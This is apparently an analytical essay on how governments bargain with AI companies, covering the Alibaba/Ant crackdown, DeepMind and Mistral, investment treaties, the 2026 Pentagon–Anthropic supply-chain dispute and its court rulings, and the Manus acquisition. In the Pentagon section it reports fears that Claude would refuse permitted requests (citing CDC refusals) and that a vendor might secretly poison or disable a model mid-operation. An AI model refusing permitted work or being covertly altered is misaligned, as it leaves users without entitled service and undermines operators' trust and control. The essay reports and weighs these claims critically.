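In April 2021, the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for preventing merchants from selling on rival platforms. The fine equaled 4 per cent of its 2019 sales in China. Regulators also told Ant to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision and to bring its lending business under stricter rules. In January 2023, Ma gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50 per cent to about 6 per cent. Six months later, regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan and said most of the problems at large financial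 platforms had been fixed.

The obsolescing bargain seems to explain this fairly well, but there was also an ordinary case for regulation. For years, officials let the companies grow under light rules, then tightened those rules once the businesses were large and rooted in China. However, Ant also arranged huge numbers of consumer loans while keeping only about 2 per cent of them on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying. A regulator might have acted on that risk regardless of who owned the company. The timing, so soon after the speech, is better evidence that Ma's political behavior mattered.

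The terms did not keep getting worse. In February 2025, Xi Jinping invited Ma and other technology executives to a meeting in Beijing and expressed support for private business. A week later, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. China's economy had slowed, and the government wanted companies that could compete with American AI, so its outside option in the bargaining formula had become worse. The two sides had also kept dealing with each other on many issues, which fits the political bargaining model better than Vernon's single reversal.

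Foreign shareholders did not shield Alibaba. It had American investors, a New York listing and a large Japanese shareholder, SoftBank, yet it lost more than two thirds of its market value in the two years after the speech. Chinese nationality has been no less binding since the rapprochement, as Beijing has scrutinized the foreign sale of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, and limited foreign travel by some AI staff.

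Yukos and Ant show that domestic nationality is not enough to protect a firm. But both are extreme cases from authoritarian countries, where courts rarely stop the leadership and owners cannot vote it out, so they don't indicate how often an elected government would behave the same way.

### Labs with mixed nationality

Some firms are hard to assign to one country. The local director of a multinational's Ukrainian business told Wellhausen, "We are technically British, people think we're American, and I'm Australian". Ownership, headquarters and staff can each give a different government some leverage over a firm, as they do with two of Europe's best-known AI labs.

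Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where it began in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, so its ultimate owner is Alphabet, Google's American parent company. Britain is DeepMind's home state if judged by headquarters, but in a dispute with Alphabet, it is closer to a host state dealing with a foreign multinational's subsidiary.

The British government can tax DeepMind, enforce data-protection and employment law in its offices, decide which foreign researchers get visas, and require licenses to export sensitive technology. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can also block or attach conditions to acquisitions of companies or technology that threaten national security. The Act covers only deals made since November 2020, so it does not apply to Google's purchase of DeepMind.

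Britain cannot choose DeepMind's directors or decide what Google does with the lab's research. Even DeepMind's own leaders spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure that would give them more independence, and the talks ended in 2021 without one. Parliament could pass a law demanding more control, but Alphabet could move work and staff to California and ask the US government for help.

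Google has had help from the US government before. In 2020, Britain introduced a 2 per cent tax on the revenue that large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users, and Google was an obvious target. The US government announced tariffs on British goods in June 2021, suspended them immediately to allow for talks, and dropped them that November after a compromise. American pressure gave the companies some protection, but Britain kept the tax while it waited for new international rules. A British-owned search engine would have had no foreign government threatening tariffs on its behalf.

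American ownership also exposes DeepMind to American orders. If the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive for a Google model, staff in London who are not American citizens or residents might need a license to work on it, and the British government could object but could not grant the license itself.

Mistral, the leading French AI lab, has French founders and is incorporated and headquartered in France, but much of its money comes from abroad. Since 2023, its investors have included the American venture firms Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst, along with Microsoft and Nvidia. In September 2025, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion and became its largest shareholder, with about 11 per cent. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, also owns a stake.

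France has supported Mistral in other ways. In late 2023, the French government pressed for lighter European rules on general-purpose AI models, as Mistral wanted. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was one of Mistral's advisers and early shareholders. In February 2025, President Macron publicly urged people to download Mistral's chatbot. Political connections like these could protect a domestic firm, and a foreign lab would find them difficult to acquire.

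The French government can block foreign takeovers in sensitive technologies, including AI, or make them conditional on keeping work in France. For an unlisted company, investors from outside Europe need approval once they pass 25 per cent of the votes, while European investors need it only to take control. ASML's stake in Mistral was below both limits. The state can also set conditions when its ministries and armed forces buy Mistral's models.

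The French government has less freedom to help Mistral than a government outside the European Union would. It cannot exempt the company from the EU's AI Act, and European state-aid rules limit the subsidies it can offer. It also cannot make foreign investors pay for the next generation of models. If France pressed Mistral as hard as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic, those investors could keep their shares but decline to buy more. The French state would then have to provide the money itself or accept a smaller lab.

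## What legal protection a firm has against its own government

Investors can check a government that mistreats an AI lab by refusing to fund the lab's next model. Courts can also check it, though they protect foreign and domestic firms differently. Under an investment treaty, a foreign firm can win compensation when a government breaks a promise. A domestic firm relies on its country's constitution and administrative law, which can block the government's action entirely. In 2026 Anthropic challenged the Pentagon under American law, and two courts reached opposite results on nearly the same facts.

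### Why investment treaties exclude domestic firms

Most investment treaties are agreements between two governments, each of which promises to protect the other country's investors. A typical treaty bars expropriation without compensation and requires fair treatment. An investor that thinks the host government has broken these promises can start arbitration without asking its home government for help. The arbitrators can order the host government to pay, but they rarely order it to reverse a policy.

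The nationality requirement follows from this exchange. A German investor in Argentina can use the treaty between the two countries, but an Argentine investor cannot, because Argentina promised nothing in it to its own citizens. Similarly, the ICSID Convention of 1965, which created the World Bank's arbitration center for such disputes, covers only disputes between a member state and a national of another member state, and it excludes people who also hold the host's nationality. A locally incorporated company qualifies only if foreigners control it and both sides have agreed to treat it as foreign.

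A company's nationality often depends on where it is registered, so owners can sometimes use a foreign company to bring a claim against their own government. In *Tokios Tokelés v. Ukraine* (2004), a tribunal let a Lithuanian company bring a claim against Ukraine even though Ukrainians owned 99 per cent of it. The Cypriot companies in the Yukos case relied on a similar rule. Some treaties let the host state deny protection to shell companies owned by its own citizens. Tribunals may also reject a claim from a firm that changed its nationality after it could foresee the dispute. In 2015, a tribunal rejected Philip Morris's challenge to Australia's cigarette packaging rules for this reason, because the firm had put its Australian business under a Hong Kong company before bringing the claim.

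An American lab that feared Washington therefore could not count on a foreign holding company for protection. The lab's foreign shareholders might have claims, since many treaties count shares as an investment, but only if their country has a treaty with the United States. The 2012 US model treaty also lets each side take any measure it considers necessary for its essential security. The US government would almost certainly invoke that clause in a dispute over military AI, so a treaty might give even a foreign lab little protection.

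### How a treaty repairs the bargain

In *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal (2015) describe dealings between a developing country and a foreign resource company as a hold-up problem, in which whoever invests first is exposed to new demands from the other side. The company therefore has a reason to use whatever means it has to influence who governs the country. A treaty solves the problem by limiting the host's ability to change the terms. They present this analysis as grounding the obsolescing bargain model in each party's incentives.

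The earlier bargaining example shows how strong a treaty has to be. The foreign firm's share fell from 65 to 37.5, when it could have had 40 elsewhere. Suppose a treaty entitles the firm to the missing 27.5, and let *q* be the probability that it collects. It can then expect

*37.5 + 27.5q*

This exceeds 40 when *q* is more than one in eleven. At that point the host keeps about 60 on average, compared with the 10 it would have without the investment. A treaty can therefore attract investment even if most winning firms never collect, but not if firms can expect only the three cents per thousand dollars that the Yukos shareholders collected.

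The treaty in this example benefits the only host, which would otherwise get no investment. But Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal suggest that a few poor countries can tip all the others into signing, which leaves every country worse off than if none had signed. If the investment would have come to some country in the region anyway, the first to sign may take it from their neighbors. The neighbors then sign to win it back, and no country has an advantage, but all have given up the freedom to renegotiate.

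A home government has less reason to make such a promise to a firm that cannot easily leave. The firm therefore has to rely for protection on limits the government already faces in dealing with everyone.

### Stopping an act or putting a price on it

In 1972, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished between two ways of protecting what someone owns. Under a liability rule, another party can take it by paying a price that a court sets. Under a property rule, the other party needs the owner's consent. Investment treaties work mostly as liability rules, so a government that gains 20 from breaking a contract and has to pay 15 will break it. If a court issues an injunction, an order forbidding the act, the government has to obey or get the firm's consent, for which the firm can ask more than 15.

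The best-known American example is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the steel seizure case of 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued to get the mills back, and the government answered that they could claim compensation later.

The Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three, 55 days after the seizure. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized this order. The Court doubted that the companies could recover damages for an unlawful seizure, and thought some of their losses would be hard to measure. The companies got the mills back, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

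Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence on later cases. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the president goes against its wishes. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it, so Truman's power was at its weakest.

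On Jackson's reasoning, a firm's protection depends heavily on the statutes Congress has already passed. For example, the Defense Production Act of 1950 allowed some seizures at the time. Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met its conditions and called its procedure too slow. The companies would have had a much harder case if he had followed the Act.

In *Youngstown*, the government also took property. But a government can hurt a firm by refusing to buy from it, and American law gives officials wide freedom to choose their suppliers.

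### The contract and the ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted what followed, mostly from undisputed facts, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

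The terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would attack people without human control. They permitted many other uses, including offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

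In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required similar wording in all of the department's AI contracts. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

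Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave practical reasons as well as moral ones. He said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law was not enough. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

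The Pentagon thought a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits. This understandably alarmed the Pentagon, since even someone who shares Amodei's doubts about autonomous weapons could object to a private company deciding such a request in the middle of an operation.

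Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier's products from specified government systems and contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

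Today the act mainly lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them ahead of others. Using it to impose terms that a supplier had refused would have been unusual, and forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would have gone further. No court had to decide whether the act allows either use, because the administration had apparently dropped the idea by 27 February, as Lawfare reported. Lin later pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger.

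Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation. He also forbade any company that did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unrelated to defense.

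### Two statutes with two definitions of risk

Hegseth made the designation under two laws. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in its brief that it received notice on 4 March but did not see the determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense legislation for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
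| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious insertion of an unwanted function, or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious insertion of an unwanted function, extraction of data, or other manipulation |
| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |

Anthropic had to bring two cases because a supplier can ask only the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review an exclusion under § 4713. The supplier must ask within 60 days of the notice, according to Hickey (2026) in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

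Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that AI models are very vulnerable to manipulation, and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its limits. He also complained that Anthropic was increasingly hostile in the press, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The government's lawyers added that Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

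### The California judgment

Judge Lin blocked all the sanctions before her with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. Her final judgment of 27 August made the block permanent for most of the agencies involved. It left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully and buy AI from other suppliers.

By August, the Pentagon had abandoned its main technical argument. Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers of defense software could do the same, and that the government had given no reason to expect it from Anthropic.

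She also found that § 3252 did not fit Anthropic's conduct. Congress wrote it to deal with adversaries who secretly tamper with equipment, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them. Hegseth had also skipped some required steps. He did not tell congressional committees what milder measures he had considered. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, although the Pentagon's rules assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence.

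Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and attacked its "rhetoric", and the sanctions came the day after Amodei publicly refused. The government said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. But the two restrictions had been in force since 2024 without any recorded concern about the supply chain. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

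Lin also ruled that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and heard a reply before acting, as Fifth Amendment due process normally requires. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company. The court held that the Pentagon had to give Hesai notice of its evidence and a chance to respond before applying the label, but it returned the case to the Pentagon without canceling the label. Foreign firms can therefore use some of the same American legal protections as domestic ones, but a domestic firm cannot use an investment treaty against its own government.

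*Youngstown* helped Anthropic only in part. Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had not shown that he clearly lacked any authority to tell agencies to stop using a product. But she cited *Youngstown* when the government objected that a court cannot issue a judgment against the president. The steel companies in that case had sued Sawyer rather than Truman, and Lin could likewise forbid the agencies to carry out Trump's order.

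### The D.C. Circuit's decision

In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered Anthropic's case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war. They accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026) and agreed to hear the case quickly.

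On 25 September the court ruled for the government, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252 but held that § 4713 does not require a bad motive. They accepted that Anthropic may have had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

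The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract. Anthropic had acknowledged that it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges relied on the refusals at one agency and on evidence that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation.

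The majority is right that motive matters little to a soldier whose software stops working. Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. But two of the examples are weak. Lin found that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial Claude and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. She also noted that, before the sanctions, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation in question.

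Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought § 4713 requires the same kind of malicious intent as § 3252. She argued that a supplier who enforces its limits in an "honest and upfront" way does not pose the kind of danger the law covers (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Much of this disagreement is about the words "otherwise manipulate". Courts often read a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it. Sabotage is malicious, and the law covers introducing an unwanted function only when it is done "maliciously", so Anthropic argued that manipulation must be malicious too. The majority could answer that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item, and that someone can extract data without meaning harm. Both readings seem possible. The majority resolved the doubt in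 the government's favor because the case involved national security, so the broad reading rests on deference as well as on the wording.

The two courts also disagreed about the Constitution, and the statutes do not explain that disagreement. Both accepted that Anthropic had spoken on a protected subject and that the government had then acted against the company. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between the speech and the government's action, because it believed the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Lin rejected that explanation, partly because the government would still have feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model even if the company had signed.

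But the courts were reviewing different acts. Lin reviewed Trump's ban on all federal use and Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, and neither looks like an ordinary response to a failed negotiation. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion from Pentagon work, which is closer to a customer's decision not to buy. Still, Hegseth announced the designation in the same post as the wider sanctions, so his motives for the two probably overlapped.

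The D.C. Circuit accepted that notice after the fact satisfied due process. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges pointed to the start of the Iran War within days of the dispute. According to Mondaq, they treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the statute's notice procedure as harmless. The urgency that timing suggests is hard to reconcile with the six months the Pentagon gave itself to keep using Claude.

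At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could stop buying a model that did not meet its needs (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). The government's best answer is that Claude could still reach the Pentagon inside another company's product. This worry is reasonable, but Lin noted that Michael did not mention it in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict some subcontractors.

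### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, repeating all of its arguments. Foretek (2026) reported in Law360 that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. The case was still open in November.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and such requests usually fail. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also thinks Anthropic has a better chance than most, given the dissent, the conflict with the California ruling and the importance of the issue to other contractors.

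The government's claim that little is at stake for anyone else is not very convincing. The law firm asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection. Under the majority's reading, a supplier's open refusal to do something may be enough to make it a supply chain risk, if officials can reasonably say that the refusal threatens their operations.

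### What the courts stopped and what Anthropic lost

The courts stopped the broadest sanctions but left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon work.

| Action against Anthropic | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Order to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act | The government threatened it but never issued one |
| Ban on use by all federal agencies | Lin blocked it on 26 March, and permanently for most of the agencies in August |
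| Ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it on the same dates, and the government conceded that no statute authorized it |
| Exclusion under § 3252 | Lin blocked it on the same dates |
| Exclusion from Pentagon procurement under § 4713 | In force since March |
| Pentagon's choice to buy from others | Lawful throughout |

The surviving exclusion generally bars a contractor only from using Claude to perform its Pentagon contract. The contractor can still use Claude for other customers or in its own back office. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. In mid-October, Steptoe found that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly. But the Pentagon had also suggested that the exclusion covered some uses outside its contracts, which may go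 beyond what the statute allows.

Anthropic therefore got quick relief from the sanctions that threatened its wider business. The contractor ban lasted 27 days before Lin blocked it. The Yukos shareholders, by comparison, waited until 2014 for an award over a company that Russia had bankrupted by 2006. In the § 4713 case, however, the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule, and the exclusion remained in force the whole time.

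Anthropic says that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The evidence the company gave Lin, however, was a forecast. It expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026, if all the sanctions took effect. Lin blocked most of them within a month, so the forecast is a poor guide to actual losses.

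The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded smaller and more certain losses. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the relationship. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon also canceled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government told Lin that it had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts.

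Anthropic is unlikely to recover much of this money. Under the federal law that lets companies challenge agency decisions, courts can cancel a decision but cannot award damages for it. A firm can claim compensation when the government takes its property, but it is much harder to argue that a customer who leaves because of a government order counts as property. By contrast, a firm that wins a treaty claim may receive full compensation without getting its business back.

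The government's reported growth figures for Anthropic do not show that the sanctions were harmless either. They came from April and June, when the injunction was already in place, so Lin gave them little weight. The figures are about equally consistent with the injunction having worked and with Anthropic never having needed it.

Legal protection also affects a negotiation before anyone goes to court. In the earlier example, a threatened penalty of 20 cut the home firm's share from 47.5 to 37.5. If the firm expects courts to stop three quarters of the penalty, its outside option falls only from 5 to 0 and its share to 45. The firm then expects to lose less by refusing the government's terms. Anthropic, however, had to refuse in February without knowing which sanctions the courts would block. A lab with less money for lawyers, or one that sold mainly to the Pentagon, might have accepted the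 terms.

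## Whether the firm can leave and whether the state can replace it

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had many other customers, and the Pentagon could do without Anthropic because other labs wanted the work. These alternatives are the outside options in the bargaining formula, *f* for the firm and *s* for the state. Prediction 4 is that the outside options determine the split, and prediction 3 is that a firm keeps its terms as long as the state cannot replicate its technology. In 2026, China pulled back a start-up that had moved abroad, a US order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide, and the Pentagon spent seven months replacing Claude.

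### What a firm can move

A lab can build its next data center abroad, move its headquarters, or try to get beyond its home government's reach altogether. These moves give it very different amounts of bargaining power.

In 2025, Anthropic warned that a shortage of electricity might drive developers overseas, referring mainly to data centers. A lab that builds abroad can get electricity sooner, and perhaps a subsidy. But the parent company stays under home law, and it may need American licenses to ship advanced chips to the site. It also becomes a foreign investor with an expensive sunk asset, so it enters the obsolescing bargain Vernon described with the host government while still having to bargain with its home government.

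A firm that moves its headquarters abroad comes under new company law and new courts, but its tax status may not change. American tax law usually still treats a company that moves its legal home abroad as American if its former shareholders own at least 80 per cent of the new parent. The old home government may also control the export of model weights and training methods to that parent. Selling the company to foreigners may also fail, because governments can undo a sale after it closes. In 2019, American officials told Grindr's Chinese owner to sell the dating app, more than a year after it had completed the purchase.

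To escape its home government's jurisdiction, a firm has to move its technology, people and money. American export rules cover American technology wherever it is, even when it moves between two foreign countries. They can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export.

China's outbound investment rules took effect on 1 July 2026 and cover overseas investments from start to finish, according to Reed Smith (2026). They let the government review transfers of assets abroad for security risks, order investors to dispose of shares and fine those who disobey, as The Jerusalem Post reports. China can also stop its citizens from leaving the country.

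| What the firm moves | What it gains | What its home government can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A data center | Power, permits, perhaps a subsidy | Regulate the parent, license chip exports, control who uses the models |
| Its headquarters | New company law and courts | Control technology developed at home, review a foreign sale and, in China, keep founders from leaving |
| Its people, technology, assets and customers | Distance from the home government's courts and officials | Close its market or withhold chips |

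A frontier lab also has few countries it could move to. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. The cost of staying at the leading edge has been growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year. An American lab that left the United States and ruled out China would therefore have to fit its next training run into a small part of the world's capacity, or rent capacity from American companies abroad. This would keep *f* low even if no law stopped the lab from leaving.

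### How Manus left China and came back

Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind the AI agent Manus, had much less to move than a frontier lab. It was founded in 2022, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, and launched Manus in March 2025 to browse the internet and write reports. Chinese state media hailed Manus as a possible successor to DeepSeek, the country's best-known AI lab, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Become Manus’ Largest Shareholder Amid Beijing’s Order* (2026).

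That summer, the company rebranded itself as a Singapore business and laid off staff in China (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)). It kept only core technical staff and stopped serving the Chinese market, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*). Prior (2026) says it moved partly to get around American investment restrictions and partly to reach customers worldwide (*China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*). So Manus was originally escaping the disadvantages of being Chinese in the American market at least as much as it was escaping Beijing.

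On 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it had bought Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion. China's Commerce Ministry opened an investigation in January. In March, officials called the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Reuters' sources (Quartz, 2026). Meta said the deal met all legal requirements. Former Manus employees kept working at its Singapore office while their founders could not leave China.

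In a one-line statement on 27 April, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and told the companies to withdraw (Crellin 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Beijing reportedly gave them several weeks to reverse the deal and restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original state (The Next Web, *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*).

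Gordon (2026) doubted in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that anyone knew how to unwind the deal. Unwinding it took four months. Meta separated its operations from Manus and stopped sharing data with it. Early investors, including the Chinese internet company Tencent, planned to buy Manus back for about what Meta had paid. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. By July, Tencent was in talks to become Manus's largest shareholder.

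In August, Manus told some users that it had to delete data they had generated since the sale. On 1 September, it announced that it was independent again, under its founders. Within weeks it was hiring a team to build products for China and working with Chinese model developers, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*. It still had overseas users and released a new version for them. Yu (2026), in *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset*, calls the episode a failed attempt to capture opportunities beyond China.

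Beijing's power over Manus came from the people and assets still within its reach, above all the two founders. The firm had already moved most of its business, and it had no fixed assets comparable to a mine or refinery to leave behind. If the founders had stayed in Singapore in March, the order would probably have been much harder to enforce. The case supports prediction 4 because the state improved its position by removing the firm's best alternative, but it provides little evidence about sunk assets.

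The original owners may have lost little money. If the buyback went ahead at around $2 billion, they returned to Meta roughly what it had paid them. But they lost the right to sell to the highest bidder, and other founders considering a move to Singapore will know they could lose it too.

### Travel limits on Chinese AI staff

Reports of wider travel limits followed, and only some of them are confirmed.

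| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Exit bans for citizens who break export-control or technology-transfer rules | Confirmed in a published regulation, in force since 15 September 2026 |
| Exit bans on the two Manus founders | News reports citing unnamed people |
| Government approval before leading AI staff travel abroad | News reports citing unnamed people |
| Surrender of passports by some DeepSeek staff | One news report |
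| Approval for the families of some executives | News reports citing unnamed people |

The confirmed rule is Article 4 of State Council Order No. 841, which Premier Li Qiang signed and the government published on 31 July. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives a translation. The article lets the commerce department and other central bodies bar a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person has violated rules, such as those on exporting technology, in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Other exit bans in the article last from six months to three years, but this one has no stated limit. The authorities must give written reasons unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

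Prior says the regulation targets professionals in AI, batteries and rare earths, but Article 4 names no industry. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers who advise companies on the rule, stress that officials need a violation and cannot ban someone merely for their occupation or employer. But they list moving a core team abroad, as Manus did, as a case that calls for particular care. Analysts quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) think the wording is vague enough to give officials wide discretion. As of 6 November, Timewell (2026), writing for Japanese companies, had found no implementing rules and no reported application.

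The unconfirmed limits would go further, since they do not depend on a violation. Bloomberg reported that officials had told some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad, and had chosen them for their importance to the country as well as their rank (carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). The ministry and both companies did not respond to questions. In late September, Bloomberg added that the requirement now covered the spouses and children of certain executives (InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026)). The claim about passports comes from the news site The Information.

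These reports are plausible, because China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and managers of state companies. American labs get much of their protection from their researchers' freedom to leave, which jhallard assumed in arguing that coercion would ruin a lab. If the reports are right, Chinese researchers have less of that freedom. They can still resign, but may be unable to take a job abroad.

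The limits could also hurt the government. The Straits Times notes that ambitious engineers may decide to go abroad early, before anyone considers them important. A firm that grows up at home has no moment of entry, but this decision gives its engineers something like one. Young engineers who expect to lose the right to leave will want better terms for staying or will go while they still can, much as Vernon's investor did. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis whom Prior quotes, thinks restricting skilled workers will do more damage than tightening controls on money.

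### The export-control order on Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to decide who could use two of Anthropic's models, without stopping anyone from leaving the country. Fable 5 was generally available. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic offered it to far fewer customers.

The Commerce Department can require a single company to get a license for a particular export by sending it an "is-informed" letter, without writing a general rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed such a letter on 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

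Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the extension: a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

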